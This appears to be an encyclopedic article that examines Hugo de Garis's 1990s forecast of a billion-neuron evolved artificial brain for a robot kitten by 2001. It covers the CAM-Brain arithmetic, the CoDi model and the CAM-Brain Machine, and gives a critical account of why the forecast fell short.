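# Hugo de Garis's forecast of a billion-neuron artificial brain for a robot kitten by 2001

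## The forecast and the calculation behind it

In 1993 Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto, Japan, started a project to build what he called an artificial brain, with a billion artificial neurons, by 2001. He planned to use it to control a life-size robot kitten called Robokoneko (Japanese for "robot child cat"). He named the project CAM-Brain, after the cellular automata machines, or CAMs, that would run it. The Colorado company Genobyte built a special computer for the project that could hold at most 75 million neurons and went into use in December 1999. No brain of this kind ever controlled a physical robot kitten.

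De Garis began in theoretical physics, where he worked with the quantum theorist David Bohm, and then moved to artificial intelligence, according to the profile *Hugo de Garis*. He received his doctorate in Brussels in January 1992, spent that year as a postdoctoral fellow at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, and then joined ATR, where he headed the Brain Builder Group until February 2000. In a 1999 biography, the Krasnow Institute, a research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, credited him with being the first, in 1989, to evolve neural networks whose output changes over time.

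An artificial neuron adds up incoming signals and fires when the sum passes a threshold. Most networks first multiply each signal by a weight, and the weights and connections determine what the network does. De Garis used a genetic algorithm to choose both. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate solutions, keeps the best, and mixes and mutates them to make the next generation. It does this by altering each candidate's chromosome, the string of bits or instructions that tells a network how to grow. The score, called fitness, measures how closely the network's output matches the desired output.

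He grew these networks in a cellular automaton (CA), a grid of cells that all update at the same time. Each cell's next state is set by a fixed rule and depends only on its current state and those of its neighbours. In *An artificial brain* (2001), de Garis and Michael Korkin, the founder of Genobyte, compare the CA to a coloured chessboard. An orange square with red above it, yellow to its right, blue below and green to its left might turn brown at the next tick. A module is one small network evolved for one specified job. De Garis uses "artificial brain" to mean tens of thousands or more of these modules, which people connect according to their own plan.

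### From an aim to an expectation

The forecast changed as de Garis repeated it. In the abstract of his 1994 article *An Artificial Brain*, he gave the year 2001 but did not mention a billion neurons. He wrote that the brain "should initially contain thousands" of modules and control about 1,000 behaviours in a robot kitten. The article's subtitle gave a larger figure of a million modules, in a machine of a trillion cells. At his estimate of about 15 neurons per module, a million modules would contain about 15 million neurons, well short of a billion. He later said the billion-neuron goal dated from 1993, for instance in a 1999 text that a reader copied into the comments under Slashdot's *CAM-Brain* story.

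In *The Evolutionary Engineering of a Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001*, de Garis (1995) wrote that a thousand neurons might be feasible "within a year or so", a million within five years, and a billion or more by 2001, and concluded, "This is our aim." The last stage required a thousandfold increase in about a year and depended on nano-scale electronics that nobody had yet turned into a computer. He used much the same wording in *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), the fullest account of the project, which he wrote mostly in December 1995. He called the billion neurons the project's "aim", but also wrote that the project "fully intends" to build artificial brains before the end of 2001.

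In late 1996 the aim became a prediction. *de Garis brain project* (Broderick, 1996), a mailing-list post, quotes de Garis's web page: "I expect, with the help of my group, to build an artificial brain" of a billion neurons by 2001. De Garis added that the group already had 10 million neurons and expected to reach its target on time. The abstract for his 1997 seminar, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, repeats the claim in the third person: the group "expects to achieve its target on time".

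The CAM-Brain Machine is the likely reason for the new tone. De Garis and Korkin had sketched it in September 1996, and ATR signed a contract for it on Christmas Eve. In his announcement, which Leitl (1997) reposted in *"CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)" Contract Signed!*, de Garis admitted that people had so far responded to the billion-neuron goal with "wait and see, tinged with a bit of scepticism", but wrote that the machine would change this.

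The intermediate dates soon slipped. In the 1997 abstract, de Garis expected the machine, the kitten's body and a 10,000-module design for its brain by the end of that year. Broderick (1997), in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, checked the web page again in December and found the machine due in summer 1998 and the kitten in April 1999. The billion neurons were still due "on time" in 2001.

That December page also contains a staffing plan that is hard to reconcile with the forecast. De Garis proposed a brain of 100,000 modules in 1999–2000, a million in 2001–2002, and ten million in 2003–2005, with 2,000 engineers. At his estimate of roughly 100 neurons per module, the brain would reach 100 million neurons in 2001–2002 and a billion only in 2003–2005, two to four years later than forecast. The plan fits the forecast only if modules grew about tenfold, to roughly the size that the finished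 machine could handle.

The 10 million neurons that the group "already" had probably came from its work with the CAM-8, a cellular automata machine from MIT that updates 200 million cells a second and was the group's fastest hardware in 1996. In April of that year de Garis reported a poster of eight square metres showing 100,000 neurons, and guessed that the number would be a million within a year. His colleague Felix Gers then helped him devise a much simpler model. With it, Gers and de Garis (1997) reported, the CAM-8 could grow "a neural structure with several million neurons" in a space of 128 million cells. Ten million neurons in that space would have about 13 cells each, close to the 12 per neuron in the finished machine, whose modules have up to 1,152 neurons in 13,824 cells. The number therefore fits a grid that the CAM-8 had filled with neurons and their wiring. Growing such a structure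 takes one pass through the growth phase, but evolving it to do something useful takes thousands of passes, each followed by a test. The 10 million figure is no evidence that the group had evolved a useful structure of that size.

### LIZZY and the slow Macintosh

De Garis's confidence came from a simulated lizard called LIZZY. Julia Damerow, in *Genetic Programming*, describes it as a rectangular wire frame with four legs and a V-shaped antenna. A separate neural network produced each of its behaviours, such as walking straight, turning, pecking at food and mating. Other networks detected the frequency or strength of signals from prey, mates and predators. A layer between the detectors and the behaviours chose which behaviour to switch on. De Garis first used ordinary if-then rules for this layer because they ran faster, and then proposed evolved networks for it too, as he explained in *Circuits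 of Production Rule GenNets* (1993).

In the 1996 paper, de Garis recalled that "virtually every neural net that the author tried to evolve, evolved successfully," but each module he added made LIZZY move more slowly on the screen of his Macintosh II. De Garis and Korkin put the practical limit at about a dozen modules, but de Garis was already thinking of a robot kitten with a thousand behaviours.

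From this he concluded that evolution worked and that computers were too slow for it. The first conclusion was reasonable for small networks with one job each. But he could learn very little from a dozen modules on a Macintosh about whether ten thousand would work together, or how long people would need to decide what each should do. He planned the project around speed, the obstacle he had already met.

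In the summer of 1992, a colleague at George Mason University told de Garis about field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits can be rewired by loading new data. De Garis saw that a genetic algorithm could supply the data, so that circuits would evolve at electronic speed. The technology was still at an early stage, so as a compromise he planned to store the cells of a cellular automaton in ordinary computer memory, which was cheap, and find a fast processor to update them. In *A 50,000 Neuron Artificial Brain*, an undated note from his ATR years, he called a billion neurons by 2001 "quite feasible because RAM is cheap" and named the processor as the bottleneck.

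### The first model

ATR applied for a Japanese patent on the first version in October 1993. *Neuronic Cellular Automaton and Optimizer Employing the Same* (de Garis and Hemmi, 1995) describes how it works. A network starts as a short trail three cells wide. The two outer rows form a sheath, and growth signals travel down the middle row. When a signal reaches the end of the trail, the trail gets longer, turns or splits, depending on the signal.

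The rules that move the signals are local. In one example from the 1996 paper, a cell in state 1 changes to state 5 if the cell on its left is in state 5 and its other three neighbours are in state 2. This moves a signal one cell to the right. De Garis wrote all such rules by hand, and the genetic algorithm altered only the sequence of growth signals, which was the chromosome.

Once growth has finished, the same trails carry neural signals. Some trails are axons, which lead away from a neuron, and others are dendrites, which lead towards one. Where an axon and a dendrite collide, they form a synapse, and the signal crosses from the axon to the dendrite. It then weakens in proportion to the distance left to the neuron. This distance therefore acts as a weight, which evolution can change by moving the synapse.

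The trouble was the number of ways in which trails can collide, since each needed its own rules. De Garis at one point feared years of hand-coding. He cut the number of cases by making trails grow on a coarser grid, with junctions six cells apart, and still needed 11,000 rules for the two-dimensional version, which he finished in the summer of 1994. In a plane, though, trails cannot get past one another, so a neuron can connect only to its surroundings. He treated that version as a trial and went on to three dimensions, where the rules numbered over 140,000 by December 1995 and over 160,000 by the following April. (De Garis and Korkin later gave "over 60,000", which does not agree with the count he kept while writing them.)

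De Garis ran four evolution experiments in two dimensions. The number of synapses rose steadily when he selected for it, and a constant output signal evolved "perfectly". Evolving an oscillator of a chosen frequency and strength took a full day on a workstation, and evolving a simple retina of 16 detectors, which reported the velocity of a moving line, took longer. In three dimensions, he had only checked that two neurons form roughly twice as many synapses when they have twice the space. He wrote that the whole project would have been in doubt if they had not. When he published his estimate for a billion neurons in three dimensions, he had not yet evolved a working three-dimensional network of any size.

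### The arithmetic

De Garis started from measured run times. On a Sun Sparc 10 workstation, a two-dimensional network of four neurons took 3.4 minutes to grow and 3.2 minutes to test, or 6.6 minutes for one fitness score. A population of 10 chromosomes over 100 generations needs 1,000 scores, so evolving the four-neuron network would take 110 hours, or 4.6 days.

The CAM-8 could do the same job much faster. The four neurons occupied a square of 10,000 cells, which the machine could update in 50 microseconds. De Garis allowed 1,000 updates of the whole square for growth and testing, so computing one score would take 50 milliseconds and the whole run would take 50 seconds.

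He then moved to three dimensions. A cube with 100 cells on each side holds a million cells and, he estimated, about 40 neurons. The work is

1,000,000 cells × 1,000 clock cycles × 10 candidates × 100 generations = 10¹² cell updates.

One CAM-8 box would need 5,000 seconds for 40 neurons, and ten boxes would need a little over eight minutes. De Garis scaled the ten-box time in proportion to the number of neurons. A thousand neurons would take 25 times as long, about 3.5 hours, and a million would take nearly five months.

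De Garis extrapolated from a million neurons to a billion by assuming that the speed and density of electronic components would each keep doubling every two years. Four doublings in eight years would multiply each by 16, for a combined factor of 256. A hypothetical "CAM-2001" would thus update 51.2 billion cells a second. Ten of these machines could evolve a million neurons in 13.6 hours and a billion in about 19 months. A hundred could evolve a billion in about two months.

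| Neurons | Cells | Machines | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 1 Sparc 10 | 4.6 days |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1 CAM-8 | 50 seconds |
| 40 | 1 million | 10 CAM-8s | 8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 25 million | 10 CAM-8s | 3.5 hours |
| 1 million | 25 billion | 10 CAM-8s | 5 months |
| 1 million | 25 billion | 10 CAM-2001s | 13.6 hours |
| 1 billion | 25 trillion | 10 CAM-2001s | 19 months |
| 1 billion | 25 trillion | 100 CAM-2001s | 2 months |

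### The assumptions

The multiplication is correct, and the assumption about speed held up well. De Garis and Korkin reported that the machine Genobyte built ran at 130 billion cell updates a second, more than twice the speed of the imagined CAM-2001, and two years early. De Garis wrote his paper at the end of 1995 but counted "the next eight years" to 2001. Eight years is about right for the hardware, because his starting point was the CAM-8, which *CAM-8* (Margolus, 1993) described in December 1993. However, the schedule was tighter than the table suggests. A machine made from the electronics of 2001 could not start work before 2001, so a 19-month run would end in 2002 at the earliest. Only the version with 100 machines fits the deadline. At the CAM-8's price of about $40,000 a box, those machines would have cost about $4 million.

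A weaker part of the calculation is its reliance on the CAM-8, which could not yet run the three-dimensional model whose running time de Garis was estimating. The machine updates each cell by looking up the answer in a table with 65,536 entries. The two-dimensional rules fit in this lookup table because they came to about 45,000 entries with every rotation included. In three dimensions each rule has 24 rotations, which brings the total to well over three million. De Garis wrote that the project might need a new "SuperCAM", and that splitting cells into parts to get round the limit would lower the speed. The rows for 40 to a million neurons on CAM-8s in the table of estimates do not account for these problems.

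The plan also needed more cells than the hardware could hold. At 25,000 cells per neuron, a billion neurons need 25 trillion cells, yet de Garis headed this part of his paper "A Billion Neurons in a Trillion Cell CAM by 2001". A trillion cells would hold only 40 million neurons. A CAM-8 box held 32 million cells, so 100 boxes with 16 times the density would hold about 51 billion, roughly a five-hundredth of the 25 trillion needed. Arguably, the whole brain need not be in the processors at once, since modules can evolve one after another and be stored in ordinary memory. Within months, Gers and de Garis introduced a simpler model that offered a better solution. It used 12 or 13 cells per neuron, so a billion neurons would fit into about 13 billion cells. This largely solved the memory problem, but de Garis had to accept much cruder neurons.

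For the trillion-cell machine, de Garis relied on two MIT researchers, Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli, quoting their estimate that a machine updating a trillion cells every 100 picoseconds would be technologically feasible within ten years. He took this to mean by 2000, counting from a 1990 reprint, but the estimate comes from Margolus and Toffoli (1987), in *Cellular Automata Machines*, so the ten years ended in 1997. The machine they described also had a separate processor for every cell, with "some simple two-dimensional cellular-automaton rule built in", whereas de Garis needed three dimensions and more than 150,000 rules. In their next paragraph, they warned that three-dimensional machines of this kind faced serious technological problems. Chips are flat and hard to connect in a third dimension, and a solid block of processors produces heat throughout its volume but can lose it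 only through its surface.

The machine in their estimate would perform 10²² cell updates a second. The CAM-8, which came from the same MIT group six years later, performed 2 × 10⁸. The comparison is a little unfair, because according to Margolus the group designed the CAM-8 for large, inexpensive simulations rather than maximum speed. De Garis's arithmetic did not depend on the estimate, because he got to a billion neurons with machines many orders of magnitude slower. The quotation mainly made the round figure of a trillion cells seem more credible.

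The most important assumption is the proportional scaling. De Garis allowed 1,000 fitness tests for 40 neurons, and the same number for networks of a thousand, a million or a billion. For one large network this would be very optimistic, since a bigger network has far more possible wirings to search. It makes sense if the million neurons are really 25,000 separate modules of 40 neurons, each with its own eight-minute run. But then every module has to succeed on its first run, and someone still has to connect them. De Garis acknowledged that he did not know whether to evolve one module, freeze it and go on to the next, or to evolve modules together, and that he had "no clear answers or experience yet". He planned to build the tool first and find out by using it.

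De Garis wrote that the times were lower bounds, which left out "the necessary human thinking time" and the time for adding modules step by step. He did not estimate either, but five years later he and Korkin assumed that an engineer needs 30 minutes on average to think up a module's function and its fitness measure. A billion neurons in modules of 40 make 25 million modules, which at that rate would take 12.5 million hours, or more than 6,000 years of full-time work for one person. With modules of 100 neurons it would still take 2,500 years, which may be why de Garis wanted 2,000 engineers for his ten-million-module brain. When he finished the 1996 paper, six people at ATR were working on CAM-Brain, including him and two master's students.

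## How the CAM-Brain Machine evolved and ran neural networks

De Garis and Korkin saw no way to build the first model, which had tens of thousands of rules, directly into electronics. In 1996, de Garis and Felix Gers devised a simpler model called CoDi, short for "Collect and Distribute", which has so few rules that Genobyte could turn them into circuits on FPGAs. *CoDi-1Bit* (Gers, de Garis and Korkin, 1998) describes the version with one-bit signals that the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM) uses.

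Even with CoDi, the CAM-8 was too slow. In *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, written in December 1998, de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) calculated that the CAM-8 needed up to 69 minutes to evolve one module. At that rate, a brain of 10,000 modules would take about 500 days. They wanted a machine 500 times as fast.

### Growing a network

A CoDi module is a cube of 13,824 cells, with 24 along each side. Each cell has six neighbours, one for each face. Opposite sides of the cube connect, so a trail that leaves at the top re-enters at the bottom. A neuron takes up one cell, but each block of 2 × 2 × 3 cells has only one possible site for a neuron, so a module can hold at most 1,152 neurons.

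The chromosome determines which sites get a neuron, and all other cells start blank. It also gives every cell six growth bits, one per face. In de Garis and Korkin's account, the network then grows as follows:

1. At the first tick of the clock, each neuron reads its six bits. A 1 turns the blank cell next to that face into an axon cell, and a 0 turns it into a dendrite cell.
2. At each later tick, every blank cell checks the axon and dendrite cells next to it. If a neighbour's growth bit on the shared face is 1, the blank cell becomes the same type as that neighbour.
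3. The new cell stores the direction of the neighbour it grew from.
4. After several hundred ticks the trails have no more room to spread, and growth ends.

(In the 1998 design, every neuron had one axon and five dendrites.)

The full chromosome has 91,008 bits. Of these, 82,944 are growth bits, and the remaining 8,064 come to exactly seven for each neuron site. This is consistent with one bit for whether the site has a neuron and six, one for each face, for whether signals there excite or inhibit it.

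### Sending signals

The stored directions also route the signals. In a dendrite, a signal follows them back to the neuron, and in an axon it travels the opposite way, one cell per tick. Where an axon cell touches a dendrite cell, the signal can cross into the dendrite. Each signal that reaches a neuron raises or lowers a four-bit counter by 1, depending on the face where it arrives. When the counter passes a threshold, usually 2, the neuron fires and the counter returns to zero.

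Published descriptions differ on what happens when several signals reach a dendrite cell at once. In de Garis and colleagues' design, the cell combines them with an "exclusive or", so two signals cancel out. In *CoDi Technique* (1999), Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues define the cell so that two signals merge into one.

The first model had eight-bit signals that weakened with distance, but CoDi uses one-bit signals, either present or absent, and distance only delays them. De Garis and colleagues called the one-bit limit "rather severe" but accepted it because the circuits had to fit on the chips. They suggested that later machines might use more bits.

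One-bit signals also made the output hard to use. A motor needs a signal that can vary in strength, but a module puts out only a spike train, a string of ones and zeros in which each 1 is a spike. The group first tried counting the spikes over a stretch of time. This was too slow, because a signal might pass through 20 or 30 modules in turn, so the kitten might react to a waving finger many seconds late. They also tried counting how many output neurons fired at the same tick, but the result was too jerky.

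They settled on a method called convolution, in which each spike adds a short, fixed series of numbers to the output, beginning at the tick when the spike arrives. In their simplified example the series is 1, 4, 9, 5, −2 and the spike train is 1101001, with spikes at ticks 0, 1, 3 and 6:

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First spike | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | | | | |
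| Second spike | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | | | |
| Third spike | | | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | |
| Fourth spike | | | | | | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 13 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | −2 |

Summing each column gives the output, one number per tick. A second algorithm does the reverse, converting a curve into spikes. Wherever the series fits under the curve, the algorithm records a spike and subtracts the series from the curve. When the group converted a smooth curve into spikes and back, the error was about 2%. The method works less well on curves that come close to zero or change quickly. With both algorithms, an engineer could draw the output curve he wanted without thinking about spikes.

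### One evolution run

The CBM's core is 72 Xilinx XC6264 FPGA chips. Each chip holds a block of 4 × 6 × 8 cells, so together they hold exactly one module of 13,824 cells, which all update at once. The 1998 design allowed clock rates from 8.25 to 11 MHz, or 114 to 152 billion cell updates a second. The specifications that Buller and colleagues published in November 1999 give a maximum of 9.47 MHz, or 131 billion updates a second.

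A run starts with 30 to 100 random chromosomes. The chips grow a network from the first one and feed test signals into it. A separate circuit converts the output into a curve, measures its distance from the target curve at each tick and adds up the distances. A smaller total means a fitter module. Once the machine has scored every candidate, an ordinary PC connected to it selects the best.

The chips then breed the next generation. Each cell holds its own part of two parents' chromosomes and combines them, with some random mutations, so the chips can produce a complete new chromosome in nanoseconds. The cycle repeats for 200 to 600 generations.

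The largest runs would test 60,000 candidates (100 in each of 600 generations). Each test would update all 13,824 cells up to 1,000 times, for a total of up to 829 billion cell updates. That would take up to 5.5 seconds at 152 billion updates a second, or 6.3 seconds at 131 billion. De Garis and colleagues wrote that the CBM would evolve a module "in about a second", which is about right for a run of only 10,000 tests. De Garis and Korkin wrote "in seconds" instead in a later article, *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (2002).

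### What the modules could do in simulation

Genobyte delivered the machine to ATR in May 1999, but it did not go into use until December. In the meantime, the group tested CoDi modules in software. De Garis and colleagues began with "exclusive or" (XOR), which should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They wrote that failure would have cast doubt on the whole approach. They ran each of the four input combinations for 64 ticks, so a perfect score was 256. With a population of only 15, the best module scored 240 after about 20 generations. It lost 15 points because signals needed seven or eight ticks to cross the module, and one because of a stray spike.

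The group next evolved a timer that had to output 30 zeros, then 20 ones, then 20 zeros. A module with about 150 neurons did this perfectly after about 150 generations, and after 50 when the group packed the neurons more densely. A harder timer with five blocks of zeros and ones reached 95.7% of the maximum score. It got 6 of 110 bits wrong because each change came one to three ticks late.

These modules evolved quickly given the length of their chromosomes. De Garis and colleagues suggested that there may be so many adequate solutions that the search soon finds one.

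They also evolved modules that respond differently to two inputs:

- A pattern detector received a signal that switched every three ticks or one that switched every five. Over 90 ticks it put out 48 more ones for the first.
- A switchable module put out 42 more ones when its control input was off than when it was on.
- A line-motion detector received input from a grid of 12 × 12 points. It put out 35 more ones when a horizontal line moved down the grid than when 12 random points fired at each tick.

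De Garis and colleagues called the line-motion detector "quite an achievement" and compared it to the cells David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the cat's visual cortex, which respond to lines with a particular orientation and speed. But the module only had to tell a moving line from random noise, and the group reported no test with a line that moved upwards or at another speed. So it may have detected something simpler, such as neighbouring points firing together.

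Most of these modules used plain bits for input and output, because the group evolved them before it chose the convolution method. With convolution, it evolved a module whose output followed three periods of a sine wave, and another that halved its input, from 600 to 300 or from 400 to 200. A less regular curve was harder to follow, and the module De Garis and Korkin showed did so "fairly well only for a limited amount of time". They proposed dividing long movements into slices with a separate module for each, which would use more modules.

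Buller and colleagues evolved a memory unit, perhaps the most useful module. Four spikes in a row at one input switch its output on, and four at another switch it off. It scored a perfect 1.0 on 32 examples not used during evolution, a stronger result than those for the detectors. They also evolved a converter that takes longer to fire when the incoming spikes are less frequent. It scored 0.974, but only on the examples used to evolve it. Volunteers in Gdańsk ran hundreds of these evolutions on their home computers.

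Buller and colleagues expected critics to ask why anyone should prefer CoDi when other neural networks could already read handwriting and drive cars. They replied that people could have asked the Wright brothers what their aeroplane did better than a train. They argued that CoDi would eventually win because engineers could keep adding modules almost without limit. The argument depends on large numbers of modules working well together, but all these tests used single modules.

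### Results on the machine itself

De Garis published the first results from the hardware in 2001, after he had moved to Starlab, a Brussels laboratory that had bought its own CBM. *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis, De Penning and colleagues, 2001) and *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (De Garis, Buller and colleagues, 2001) reported that 100 generations of 100 candidates took "a few seconds". At 1,000 updates per test, the cell updates alone would take just over one second. Selection on the PC may account for some of the remaining time.

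The abstracts of the two papers give no scores and do not name any module that evolved or failed to evolve. Both state that single modules must evolve well enough before anyone can build a brain from them. In 2001, when the billion-neuron brain was due, the group was still testing whether the modules were good enough.

In *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, Broderick (2002) reposted an account in which de Garis recalls seeing the CAM-Brain Machine run for only "about a month". De Garis adds that it did evolve modules in a few seconds, which he calls "breath taking".

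De Garis and colleagues warned in 1998 that "not all neural net modules evolve as one would wish", and suspected that one-bit signals might be part of the reason. For his doctorate, de Garis had evolved networks with eight- to ten-bit signals and found they evolved remarkably well, though they too had limits.

### From a billion neurons to 75 million

Once the modules have evolved, the CBM runs them together as a brain. The chips can hold only one module at a time, so the machine loads each module in turn, runs it for 96 ticks and saves its output for the modules that need it. The next module loads while the current one runs, so the chips are never idle.

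The machine's memory limited how many modules it could run. Each chip had 16 megabytes, or about 1.2 gigabytes in all. In the 1998 design this was enough for 32,768 modules of 1,152 neurons, or 37.7 million neurons, which the group rounded up to 40 million. By November 1999 the limit had risen to 64,640 modules and 74.5 million neurons. The amount of memory had not changed, so Genobyte must have found a way to store each cell in about half the space.

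De Garis and colleagues acknowledged that 40 million neurons fell short of the original aim, but wrote that "the billion figure is still reachable if we really want". That sentence remained in their paper when ATR issued it in April 2000. In *Building Artificial Brains*, a student's overview of the project, McLennan (1999) also noted that the brain would have only 40 million neurons, 4% of the target, but judged the group "not far behind in its projected time line".

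The forecast was plausible as far as evolving the modules was concerned. A billion neurons would need about 868,000 modules. At 6.3 seconds each, one CBM could evolve them all in about two months if every module succeeded on its first run.

Running them would be much harder. De Garis and colleagues wrote that, to control a robot in real time, each module needs 50 to 100 ticks, 10 to 20 times a second. That is 500 to 2,000 ticks a second. Since the modules take turns, dividing the clock rate by the number of modules shows how many ticks each one gets:

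| Modules | Neurons | Ticks per second at 11 MHz | Ticks per second at 9.47 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11.5 million | 1,100 | 947 |
| 32,768 | 37.7 million | 336 | 289 |
| 64,640 | 74.5 million | 170 | 147 |
| 868,000 | 1 billion | 13 | 11 |

By the group's standard, the CBM was too slow to control a robot with a full brain of either size. At 9.47 MHz, it could run about 19,000 modules (22 million neurons) at 500 ticks a second, or about 4,700 modules (5.5 million neurons) at 2,000 ticks a second.

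The group's published figures agree with this arithmetic. Buller and colleagues wrote that the CBM would update a full brain "almost 150 times per second", but still concluded that it could control robots in "near real-time". Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* gives 300 updates a second for the smaller brain and describes this as enough for real-time control. In December 1997 de Garis's web page, which Broderick copied, had given 2,500 updates a second as an example. At the 100 billion cell updates a second mentioned there, the machine could update only about 2,900 modules, or 40 million cells, that often, although de Garis promised a brain with trillions of cells in the same passage.

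Slow updates also delay the kitten's reactions. Updating all 64,640 modules once takes about two-thirds of a second. If each module in a chain is updated just before the one that feeds it, a signal needs a full round of updates for every step, and takes about 13 seconds to pass through a chain of 20 modules. Ordering the updates carefully could avoid much of this delay, except where modules feed back into each other. The group had rejected its first method of reading spikes because of similar delays.

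More machines could in principle have solved the problem, if Genobyte had found a way to link them. About 14 CBMs could store a billion neurons, but running them at 500 ticks a second would take about 46 machines, and at 2,000 ticks about 183. Starlab's machine was priced at half a million dollars, according to the account that Broderick reposted. At that price, the hardware for a billion-neuron brain that could control a robot would have cost $23 million to $92 million.

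## The robot kitten and the brain that had to be designed for it

Robokoneko was to be a plastic kitten about 25 centimetres long and 3 kilograms in weight. De Garis and colleagues gave it 23 motors: 14 in the legs, three in the neck, two in the tail, two between the front and back halves of the body, one for the mouth and one for the camera's zoom. It would have one camera for an eye, two microphones for ears, touch sensors and a gyroscope. The brain would stay in the CBM, which used 1 to 1.5 kilowatts of power, and communicate with the body by radio. Genobyte was to build the body from parts already on the market, for tens of thousands of dollars, according to McLennan.

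### Why a kitten

De Garis and colleagues wrote that an artificial brain with nothing to control is "rather useless". They chose a robot kitten for it to control because they thought this would attract "a lot of media attention". Anyone could judge a kitten by watching it. The project's funding ran until 2001, and they expected media attention to make further funding more likely. In *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, a 1999 seminar abstract, de Garis wrote that the kitten was "purely a means to show off" the brain.

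De Garis told Berkeley Lab in January 1999 that he would have succeeded if the kitten could keep an average person amused for half an hour. The battery might not have lasted that long, since McLennan put its life at 20 to 30 minutes. It was also a weak test of the brain, because a kitten with a few dozen good tricks might pass it without tens of millions of neurons.

The planned behaviours included walking, turning, pouncing, playing with a ball, meowing with various emotions and having a short attention span. The group seemed to want one module for each. McLennan pointed out that these behaviours overlap, since playing with a ball includes striking it with a paw, which was listed separately. He thought using separate modules looked inefficient but might still work, and cited research by the psychologist Esther Thelen suggesting that movements learned for one task do not immediately transfer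 to another.

### Evolving the movements

The CBM was fast only when it could score candidates electronically, but evolving a walk required each candidate to move a body. If each trial on a real kitten took 10 seconds, the 60,000 trials of a large run would take a week of nonstop testing and more than 300 battery charges. McLennan added that a person watching the kitten could not see the difference between one generation and the next, typically about 1%.

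The group therefore replaced the body with a simulation in Working Model 3D, a commercial program that calculates how a machine moves under forces such as gravity and friction. Genobyte wrote software to connect it to the CBM. De Garis and colleagues admitted that this went against the idea of evolving everything at hardware speed, but called it "a necessary evil". They expected only a small proportion of modules to control movement and most to deal with vision, hearing and decisions. The CBM could score a vision module by feeding it test images. Decision modules are harder to score, because whether the kitten should pounce depends on what happens next, so testing them also requires a body and surroundings.

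The simulator was also too slow. It ran on an ordinary PC, which could not simulate the full kitten fast enough for evolution, so the group built a simpler kitten out of blocks. McLennan described a plan with four steps:

1. A person sets rough starting values for a movement.
2. The genetic algorithm improves the movement on the block model.
3. The best results become the starting point for evolution on the full model.
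4. The group fine-tunes the movement on the real robot.

By March 1999 the group had reached only the second step. The block kitten could walk, veer left, bow, arch its back, stretch and do a "breast stroke".

*Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, an article from about 2001, describes Korkin demonstrating a simulated kitten that walked, jumped and pranced on his laptop after several thousand generations. This may have been the full model, in which case the group had reached the third step. The group never reached the fourth step, because there was no physical kitten. In 2001 de Garis and Korkin expected one to be running around the lab in about two years, and de Garis had told Berkeley Lab almost exactly the same thing two years earlier.

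It is also doubtful that a neural network produced these movements. The article credits the CBM's network, but Korkin explained that the chromosome was "the sequence of these motor actions for each fraction of time", which means the genetic algorithm changed the motor commands directly. De Garis and Korkin describe the same procedure, in which they first evolved a movement in the simulator and then used the resulting curves as targets for modules in the CBM.

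This let the CBM run at full speed, since it only had to compare curves. But a module could score well by copying a fixed curve without being able to react when the kitten slipped or walked into a chair. In the 1998 design, the group had planned to feed the state of all 23 motors back into each movement module, which could have helped, but the modules would still have needed training on a body that slips.

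### Connecting the modules

A larger problem was how to turn thousands of modules into one brain. In a text that Leitl (1997) posted to a mailing list, de Garis called his approach a compromise in which humans would design the architecture and the modules would evolve. Engineers would draw the connections with ordinary circuit-design software, which would list them in entries such as "output 2 of module 3102 to input 134 of module 63195". Each module could receive signals from up to 188 others, so a full brain of 64,640 modules had about 12 million possible inputs.

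De Garis and colleagues planned to begin with tens of modules and work up through hundreds and thousands to tens of thousands. One of their first ideas was a system for recognising capital letters. Some modules would each look for one feature in one place, such as lines meeting halfway up the left side. Others would combine these features, and a final group would choose the letter with the strongest signal. They warned that even this final group "might not be trivial" to build. Another idea was a simple nervous system, in which some modules would detect darkness or noise and others would use these signals to switch movements on and off.

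De Garis kept postponing the large version, which he had first planned for 1997. In January 1999, he told Berkeley Lab that his task for the year was to design architectures, starting with one module and going up to 32,000. In *Re*, a forwarded email from February, De Garis (2000) called joining 64,000 modules "my biggest challenge" and admitted that he had no experience yet of putting many together.

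McLennan, who wrote his overview for Douglas Hofstadter's course "AI Hope and Hype", thought the plan contradicted itself. De Garis had argued in 1994 that people would probably have to evolve very complex systems such as brains because they could not design them. The group considered even one module of about 1,000 neurons far too complex for a person to design. Yet it expected people to design the connections between as many as 32,000 modules, which McLennan considered much harder.

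The group expected the architecture to be its biggest challenge. De Garis and colleagues proposed to test each small group of modules as a unit, then use it as part of a larger system. They also wanted to share the work among teams around the world. "Brain architects" would draw up the overall plan and send specifications to "evolutionary engineers", who would evolve the modules on their own CBMs and report back.

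This answers part of McLennan's objection. Engineers often connect parts without knowing how they work inside, as long as each part meets its specification. But evolved modules often met theirs only approximately. If each module in a chain of 20 were right 95% of the time, and any error spoiled the result, the whole chain would be right only 36% of the time. Engineers could evolve each module on the actual output of the one before it, so that it learned to cope with the errors. But then each team would have to wait for another team's module, so sharing the work would save much less time.

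McLennan also found it odd that nobody seemed to have thought of evolving the architecture too. The CBM was arguably fast enough to try, since it could update 64,640 modules for 1,000 ticks in about seven seconds and so test 60,000 architectures in about five days. However, the group's minimum for controlling a robot was 500 ticks a second, so 1,000 ticks would cover at most two seconds of the kitten's behaviour. Each architecture would also need a body to control, and the simulator was already too slow for single movements.

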